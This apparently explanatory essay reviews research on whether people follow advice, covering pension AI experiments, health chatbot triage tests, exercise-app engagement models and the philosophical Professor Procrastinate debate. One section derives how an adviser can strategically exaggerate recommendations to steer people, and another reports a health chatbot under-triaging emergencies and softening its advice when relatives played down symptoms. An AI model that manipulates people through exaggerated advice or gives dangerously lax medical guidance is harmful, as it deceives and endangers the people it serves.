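A merchant who hears that a new brake pad is selling well can raise its forecast and let the algorithm calculate how many to stock. Rejecting the algorithm's recommendation would also use that information, but discard the rest of the calculation. This difference may explain why intervention helped in this experiment and hurt in the earlier one, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of control directly. The researchers also caution that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily increase profit.

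People may also reject advice because they are pursuing a different goal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* used data on 19,417 product-store combinations from a supermarket chain and found that store managers consistently changed an automated system's recommended orders. This may be because the system minimises costs while managers' incentives reward something else. A manager who is blamed for empty shelves but not for storage costs, for example, would have good reason to order extra stock. Predicting the extra orders, as Alibaba's algorithm predicts when workers will choose larger boxes, wouldn't settle whose goal the advice should serve.

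### Savers who go part of the way

A saver can follow pension advice to any degree, unlike a buyer, who can only keep a part or remove it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 400 people followed such advice. The participants were employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions.

Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products after seeing their past returns and risks. Participants then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o. Half of each group also got a short explanation. The experiment took place in spring 2024, when both models were among the best available. The models' age matters less here than it would in a test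 of the advice's quality, because participants knew only that an AI had produced the recommendation.

To measure the response, the researchers drew a line between the two recommended portfolios and located each participant's final portfolio along it:

position = (r_A − r_C) · (p − r_C) / ‖r_A − r_C‖²

Here p is the participant's portfolio, a list of eleven percentages, and r_A and r_C are the aggressive and conservative recommendations. The dot multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results. A position of 0 matches the conservative recommendation along this line, and 1 matches the aggressive one. The two groups' average positions would have differed by 1 if everyone had adopted the advice and by about 0 if everyone had ignored it.

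The actual difference was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.43. It appeared in the risk and return of people's portfolios too:

| Aggressive compared with conservative | Difference in the advice | Difference in final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Standard deviation of returns | +6.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Share in high-risk products | +40 points | +13.7 points |
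| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 |

People therefore took on different amounts of risk depending on which model advised them. The choice of recommendation made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment for each unit of risk.

Most participants followed only part of the advice. Of the 400, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average they made about half of the recommended change. By the researchers' measure, changes that the AI hadn't suggested made up close to half of the typical revision. The explanations had no detectable effect.

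Overconfidence may be one reason for the shortfall. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, and only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But some may have formed this belief afterwards to justify their choice.

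Following advice only halfway is much less dangerous with a portfolio than with a plan with several steps. A half-and-half mix of two portfolios has the average of their expected returns, and its standard deviation is never more than the average of theirs. Someone who moves straight towards a better portfolio and stops halfway therefore gets at least part of the benefit. By contrast, in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example, following half of the advice could be worse than following none.

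The experiment tested only whether people take up advice. A real saver who moves into riskier products must also decide whether to keep them when the market falls, and anyone who sells in a panic may lose the extra return that justified the advice. The participants never faced that decision because their bonus came from a computer simulation that kept the chosen portfolio until age 60.

### Exaggerating the advice

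If people reliably go only halfway, an adviser could recommend going twice as far. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out the best exaggeration for a person who has to estimate a number. Their person averages their own first estimate, the adviser's recommendation and, some of the time, the answer of a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict what the assistant will answer, but doesn't know whether the person will ask it. The best recommendation is

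target + (target − first estimate) / r_A + Δ × (target − assistant's answer)

where r_A is the weight the person gives the adviser relative to their own first estimate. Δ grows with the chance that the person consults the assistant.

For example, the adviser may want a manager to forecast 40 repair requests when the manager's first estimate is 20. If the manager gives both numbers equal weight, the adviser should recommend 60, and the manager will forecast 40. If there is also a 50% chance that the manager asks an assistant, which will answer 25 and get the same weight as the other two numbers, Δ is about 0.31 and the adviser should recommend 64.6. The manager then forecasts 42.3 without the assistant and 36.5 with it. Unless the adviser knows whether the manager will ask the assistant, no recommendation can guarantee a forecast of 40.

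Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When participants saw recommendations from both a company's AI and a personal AI, they still gave their own first estimates about a third of the weight. A simple way of exaggerating the advice, which assumed they gave their own estimates no weight, reduced their average error but did not eliminate it.

Exaggeration is risky when people respond differently. A manager who fully trusts the adviser will forecast 60 repair requests, and a pension saver who does the same could take on far more risk than anyone intended. The model also assumes that people take each recommendation at face value. Once they learn that the adviser exaggerates, they have good reason to discount its advice, and the adviser would have to exaggerate more.

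### Health chatbots and their users

When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, the result depends on how they describe the problem, how well the model assesses it and what they do with the answer. Much of the research covers only the second of these.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each with 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In some cases of impending respiratory failure, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. When family or friends had played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care.

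The test involved no patients, so it measured whether the advice was bad, not whether people ignored it or made mistakes later. Some of these recommendations would have endangered a person who followed them perfectly.

The format of a question also affects the model's answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the test with five leading models. The models were correct in 63.6% of cases in an exam-style format and in 70.1% when the same information came in messages like those a patient might send. This suggests that the first test understated how well such tools perform in ordinary use. But real patients may leave out the symptom that matters most, and this study did not involve users either.

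Studies that do include people show that access to a capable model doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised trial, teams of students worked through simulated emergencies with or without a chatbot. Teams with the chatbot were neither faster nor more accurate, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios, all of them chose a wrong answer. The researchers' notes suggest that students wrote poor prompts and relied on the model too much. Some of the model's answers also appeared to be wrong, particularly in Finnish, so following its advice more closely would have made some teams do worse.

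Professionals often override advice they would do better to follow. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares clinicians working alone, clinicians helped by an AI model, and the model alone, using 8,723 individual judgments from six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians did better with the model than without it but worse than the model alone, so their overrides must have done more harm than good on average. They would have beaten the model if they had overruled it only when their own judgment was better.

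The gap was sometimes small. For melanoma, the model's help raised clinicians' scores by 0.084 and left them 0.021 below the model, a difference barely distinguishable from zero given the standard error of 0.011. When the model also explained its answers, clinicians scored 0.033 below it. On a coding benchmark in the same paper, people and the AI agent together passed 31.11% of the tasks, while people alone passed 18.89% and the agent alone passed 0.67%. Human judgment adds more when the machine is unreliable without it, as in the retailer's decisions about new parts.

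These clinical comparisons test single judgments and do not include later steps. There is even less evidence about whether patients act on a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found experiments in which people said they intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's. But this research mostly asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did.

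*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents designed to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Users of the agents more often said they felt ready for the visit and confident about what to ask. They reported this immediately after the conversation, before any visit, so their answers can't show whether they asked the doctor those questions.

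What patients do afterwards could easily change which medical advice is best. Suppose 1,000 people have a mild symptom that will become dangerous for 50 of them. A chatbot can tell them all to see a doctor today, or to wait and go only if the symptom gets worse. Waiting avoids 950 unnecessary visits if everyone whose symptom gets worse goes promptly. But if 40% of those 50 put it off, 20 people will get treatment too late. A test that marks "wait and watch" as correct because it suits an attentive patient assumes that patients will act optimally afterwards, and none of these chatbot studies checks that assumption.

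### When asking makes people less willing

In all of these cases, the adviser has to discover how willing a person is to follow advice. In a treatment that goes on for months, the adviser also affects that willingness. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) models an app that can recommend one treatment a day, such as a short walk. A request can burden the patient even if they ignore it, and following it can tire them or help to form a habit.

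The model represents the patient's capacity to take part with a single number, the engagement state x. It changes from one day to the next according to

x tomorrow = a·x + b (if the app makes a request) + c (if the patient carries it out) + random noise

The persistence a, between 0 and 1, is the share of today's engagement that carries over. A negative b means being asked is a burden, and a positive c means succeeding makes the patient more willing to continue. Each treatment has its own b and c. The chance that the patient carries out a request is σ(x + μ), where μ is how readily this patient accepts that treatment and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 50%, σ(2) is 88% and σ(−2) is 12%.

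To see why an app might ask for less, take a patient with a = 0.5, b = −1, and c and μ equal to 0, and leave out the noise. If the app asks for a walk every day, engagement settles at −2, because half of −2 carries over and the new request subtracts 1. Less frequent requests give the patient time to recover:

| Request | Engagement when the app asks | Chance of a walk | Walks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
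| Every day | −2 | 12% | about 44 |
| Every second day | −0.67 | 34% | about 62 |
| Every third day | −0.29 | 43% | about 52 |

Asking half as often leads to about 40% more walking. An adviser that considered only today's result would never find this out, because asking today always makes a walk today more likely.

A fixed adherence level would also mislead the designer. The app's records would show that this patient follows 12% of recommendations. In this example, the rate is that low mostly because the app asks every day, but the designer could attribute it to the patient's reluctance. With adherence fixed at 12%, the model would predict that asking half as often halves the number of walks.

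In this case, patients may ignore advice, and the advice can also do harm later. Even if the app recommends a good walk and the patient takes it, the request makes them more likely to ignore tomorrow's. The value of a recommendation therefore includes its effect on how the patient will respond to later ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubted that an adviser could compute this value over many stages. Pulick and colleagues make the calculation manageable by summarizing the patient's history in one number, so that a computer can solve for the best request at each level of engagement.

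Their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, has to learn the values of a, b, c and μ for each patient. It gives a bonus to requests whose effects are still uncertain so that it tries them, and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. It plans several days ahead using its current estimates. The researchers prove that the algorithm's average daily shortfall from the best possible policy tends to zero.

The patients in one simulation were modelled on data from a trial in which 16 office workers were randomly sent a prompt to stand up, a prompt to take a brief walk or no message each hour, for up to four working weeks. The fitted model suggests that both prompts were a burden, walking more than standing. Complying tended to raise engagement, more so for standing than for walking, so an easy request may make a harder one more likely to succeed later.

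The researchers drew 100 simulated patients from this model and followed each for 730 days. They also gave the app a motivating action that had no direct health benefit and no burden, but could raise engagement if the patient responded. The table shows how far each algorithm fell short of the best possible policy, averaged over the patients for whom that algorithm performed worst. Recommending at random scores about 1 on this scale.

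| Algorithm | Worst-served half | Worst-served 5% |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Better of two general-purpose learning algorithms | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Learns today's chance of adherence, ignores later effects | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Better of two fixed treatments | 0.53 | 1.11 |

Planning typically made little difference for 30% to 40% of patients, and for up to about half in some versions of the simulation. A single treatment was best for these patients at almost any level of engagement, so fixed or short-sighted policies did well. Planning mattered for the other patients, and it mattered more when the motivating action was stronger or the designer gave more weight to the distant future.

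These results show what an app could gain if patients behave as the model assumes. Pulick and colleagues used the trial to choose plausible numbers, and didn't test whether their model describes people better than another would. The trial prompted people hourly, while the simulated app made one request a day. The researchers also assumed the strength of the motivating action. The simulated app could observe engagement exactly, but a real one would have to ask patients how they feel each day, which may itself burden them.

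## Professor Procrastinate: should advice take a person's later mistakes as given?

The exercise app sends fewer requests to walk than the patient could meet, because a patient who gets one every day soon stops responding. Someone might object that the patient ought to walk every day, and that unwillingness is no reason to ask less of them. Since the 1970s, moral philosophers have argued about a more general question, which is whether the wrong things a person would do later affect what they ought to do now.

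The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". The professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from doing so. The book would then go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome.

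Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) that the two sides can agree about everything he can do and would do. They disagree about which of these facts determine his obligations.

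Possibilism corresponds to scoring an action by Q*, and actualism to scoring it by Q^H. Suppose the professor's review is worth 1, a review by someone else 0.7 and no review 0. A possibilist then values accepting at 1, and an actualist values it at 0. Both value declining at 0.7. This is the earlier choice between the risky option A and the safe option B, except that the professor is certain to get the next step wrong.

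The match isn't perfect, because Q^H averages over the things a person might do, whereas the philosophers usually assume there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* (2023) is an exception, and proposes a solution for people who think that free choice requires an open future. The philosophers are also asking what the professor is morally obliged to do, which could differ from the most useful advice to give him.

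### Why count what a person would do

Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly M. Smith, developed one of the first versions of actualism. *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (Goldman 1976) takes its motto from a character in an Iris Murdoch novel: "One must perform the lower act which one can manage and sustain".

Goldman imagines a lecturer, Jones, who is deciding whether to go to the office. If she goes, she could bring about the best outcome by attending a faculty meeting and voting for a language requirement that the college ought to adopt. But nobody has told her about the vote, so she would skip the meeting and talk to a student instead. She would wrongly conclude that he was faking psychological problems to get out of her course, and discourage him from seeking help, and he would have a breakdown. If she stays at home, she will prepare her lectures. Goldman thinks she ought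 to stay at home, because there is little point in prescribing an act that makes a great outcome possible if the person would do something disastrous instead.

Jones goes wrong through ignorance, but others do so through weakness. Someone choosing a present for their sister knows that she would prefer a record to a book. If they buy the record, they will like it too much to give it away, and they can't afford another present. Goldman concludes that they ought to buy the book. Similarly, a lazy academic could do a superb job of finding posts for graduate students but would neglect it. The academic shouldn't volunteer if someone competent will step in.

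Goldman supports these verdicts by appealing to how we already reason. We don't leave confidential records lying around if we expect students to read them. It makes equal sense to keep away from other people's papers if we know we can't resist reading them, because we have no more direct control over our own future acts than over other people's. We can decide now not to look, but we may change our minds later.

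Decisions about one's own interests work the same way. A doctor recommends a diaphragm over the contraceptive pill because it is medically preferable, but the patient chooses the pill because she knows she will sometimes not bother with the diaphragm. Goldman finds this perfectly rational and sees no reason why moral decisions should be different. Christopher Woodard later made a similar argument about a nervous flyer who would buy a plane ticket and then not board. Telling the flyer to buy the ticket seems silly. Michael Zimmerman, a leading possibilist, replies that boarding is within the flyer's control, so the flyer ought to buy the ticket and get on the plane.

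The argument from control is persuasive about later temptations, when the person's resolve may have gone. It is less persuasive about the professor as he answers the invitation. He would get the review written by deciding to write it and sticking to that decision, so he is not only predicting whether he will write it.

### Does actualism excuse people through their own vices?

A diligent colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept it and write the review. According to simple versions of actualism, Procrastinate escapes this duty only because he is unreliable. Zimmerman (1996), in *Actualism and possibilism*, describes a similar reviewer, Rick, who may be lazy or overcommitted. Rick could submit the review on time but wouldn't, and Zimmerman's account implies that he ought to accept the invitation anyway. The problem is worse if the unreliability is deliberate, because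 a person could then avoid a duty just by intending to do the job badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case. A murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow, but if he doesn't kill one person today, he will kill ten tomorrow. Simple actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

Goldman's paper assesses acts, not the people who perform them, which answers much of the worry about excuses. Declining may be the professor's best response to the invitation, and he may still deserve blame for the habits that make it so. But if declining is all he ought to do, he has met every obligation about the review once he declines, and it is hard to say what he is to blame for.

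Jackson and Pargetter try to preserve the professor's obligation to accept and write the review. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. The professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write the review if the options are whole plans. So a professor who declines has still failed to do something he ought to have done.

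These obligations conflict, since he can't both decline and accept. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in another passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can nevertheless do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so his reason for declining would disappear. Oddly, this solution requires them to say that the professor ought to accept and write, but deny that he ought to accept.

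Possibilism can also be too lenient, as Timmerman and Philip Swenson show with the case of Apathetic Andy. Tomorrow Andy could give his spare income to charity, whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Playing and then donating would be as good as reading and then donating, but he would actually donate only if he had read Singer. Possibilism permits him to play because he *could* still donate afterwards, whereas actualism requires him to read, and so to do something about his apathy.

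### When doing what you ought leads to disaster

The main objection to possibilism is that a person who acts on it may bring about the worst possible result. The professor accepts, as he supposedly ought to, and nobody reviews the book. Possibilism implies that he ought to accept even if somebody will die because of the work he leaves undone. Accepting would still have a Q* of 1 if the worst outcome were worth −1,000 instead of 0, because Q* leaves out outcomes that a perfect agent would avoid.

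Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman answer that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to write. The fact that he won't write doesn't give him an unconditional obligation to decline, because whether he writes is up to him. Similarly, if someone is going to drive home drunk, they ought to drive slowly, but their unconditional obligation is to take a taxi instead.

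This seems right as a reply to a professor who cites his own laziness as a reason to say no. It is less useful to a bystander who wants to prevent the disaster, because the bystander can't decide for the professor whether he will write.

### What the person can secure now

Goldman found in 1978 that actualists can't take all of a person's behaviour as given. A driver is in a tunnel behind a slow truck. She ought to stay in her lane and keep her speed, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. Given that she is changing lanes, accelerating would be better because it would disrupt traffic less. Given that she isn't accelerating, staying in her lane would be better. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the truck.

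Goldman's solution is to judge everything a person does at one moment together, and to take as given only what the person can't now control. An adviser using Q^H likewise has to treat everything the person does at a step as one action, because two corrections that are each sensible alone could be dangerous together.

Douglas Portmore built on this idea in his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*. His view, called securitism, counts a course of action as an option only if the person can secure it now. Roughly, this means they could now form an intention that, together with attitudes they could reasonably hold, would lead them to carry it out.

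Securitism gives different answers for different procrastinators. Suppose one professor would accept only as a way of letting the author down, but would write the review if he sincerely decided to. He can secure the review, so he ought to accept and write it. Another would fail to write it no matter what he resolved today. The review isn't an option for him yet, so he ought to decline. This is an attractive compromise because the advice depends on whether a resolution made now would work, not on whether the person feels like making one.

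Securitism doesn't remove the worry about vices, however. A person whose bad habits are too entrenched for any resolution to hold still escapes the duty, and may even be required to do something terrible as the lesser evil. Critics including Vessel (2016), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, press objections of this kind.

Jacob Ross uses the story of Sally to raise a different problem. Her character is excellent today, but she will be kidnapped and corrupted. No intention she forms now can prevent her from killing someone in five years. At best, she can ensure that she kills one person instead of two. Securitism therefore implies that she now has an obligation to kill one person in five years. But when the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone, and will be obliged to do so. Ross proposes that people ought at *every* time to do the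 best they can at that time, so that Sally never has an obligation to kill.

### The squash player

Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) describes a squash player who suffers a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The philosopher Michael Smith extended the example in "Internal Reasons" (1995). If the loser were calm and fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he is so furious that he would hit his opponent as soon as he got close enough.

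Smith uses the case to separate two ways an ideally rational version of the player could guide the real one. The ideal player could set an example for the real one to copy, which would mean going over to shake hands. Or the ideal player could give advice that takes the real player's temper into account, and would then tell him to smile politely and leave. Smith argues that our reasons for action come from the advice, not the example.

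A chess engine that shows a club player the move it would play itself is offering an example in this sense. That move may be a poor choice for the player, as the handshake is for the loser.

Still, the squash player's case doesn't settle the argument about Professor Procrastinate, who is able to write his review. If the squash player can't control his anger, he can't walk over and shake hands peacefully, so a possibilist can agree that he ought to leave. The case would divide actualists from possibilists only if he could keep his temper but wouldn't.

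### When the speaker is an adviser

Actualists have used advice to argue for their view. A friend who knows that the professor would never write the review ought to tell him to decline. So, they say, he ought to decline.

Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that the friend should say this but denies that it is true. In his 1986 book *Doing the Best We Can*, he argues that advisers, like everyone else, ought to do the best they can, which sometimes means giving false advice. His example is a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

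Feldman's reply defends possibilism, but it also means that an adviser can often choose what to recommend without settling the dispute. If nothing the friend says will get the review written, both camps agree that the friend's own best option is to get the professor to decline. They disagree only about whether "you ought to decline" is true. In the terms used for the chess and collision-warning systems, both camps would have an adviser use human continuation for whatever the adviser can't change.

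An adviser may be able to change much of what the person does later, though. Telling Jones about the vote and the student's illness corrects both of her mistakes, and the best advice is then to go to the office. Weakness is harder to correct with information, but a friend could offer the professor a full plan, such as accepting and setting aside the first week of June, or remind him of the last three reviews he promised. Either could make him more likely to write, so the friend should predict what he would do after hearing the advice, not what he would have done without it. If he will receive many invitations, he may also learn from a failure, as the kitchen players seem to have done.

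The friend can also make the advice conditional by saying, "Accept only if you will write it. Otherwise, decline." Actualists and possibilists can agree to this. An actualist thinks that the professor should accept if he would go on to write, and decline if he wouldn't. A possibilist thinks that he should accept and write, and that he should decline given that he won't write. They disagree about the unconditional advice to accept or to decline, and the friend has given neither. The friend also doesn't have to say anything that Feldman would call false, or assume that the professor is lazy.

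Conditional advice also makes use of what the professor knows about himself, and this is where it can go wrong. Suppose ten reviewers receive the same advice, and four of them would write the review if they accepted. With the earlier values, the results are:

| Advice | What the reviewers do | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Four write, six don't | 4.0 |
| Decline | All decline | 7.0 |
| Accept only if you will write it | All judge themselves correctly | 8.2 |
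| Accept only if you will write it | Five of the six who won't write believe they will | 4.7 |

Stating the condition helps here only if at most one of the six unreliable reviewers misjudges himself. If two do, the total falls to 6.8, which is worse than if everyone had been told to decline. Conditional advice therefore works poorly for procrastinators who sincerely expect to do better next time. It also works poorly for the furious squash player, because he may be sure that he can manage a handshake.

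A condition also takes time to weigh, and a pilot with a few seconds to avoid a collision doesn't have that time. A person may also remember "accept" and forget the condition.

Even conditional advice that everyone accepts as correct may be the wrong thing to say. Possibilists and actualists could agree that if the murderer is going to kill ten people unless he kills one, he should kill one. But telling him so might make a murder more likely, and the adviser should be trying to stop him or calling the police. Similarly, though less is at stake, telling the professor "otherwise, decline" could provide an excuse not to try, when a firm "accept, and send me a draft by June" would have got the review written.

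If the person is likely to misjudge whether the condition holds, and a mistake would be serious, the adviser has to rely on their own prediction and leave the condition out of the advice. A friend who can see the squash player shaking with rage should take him to the changing room rather than tell him to go over only if he can stay calm.
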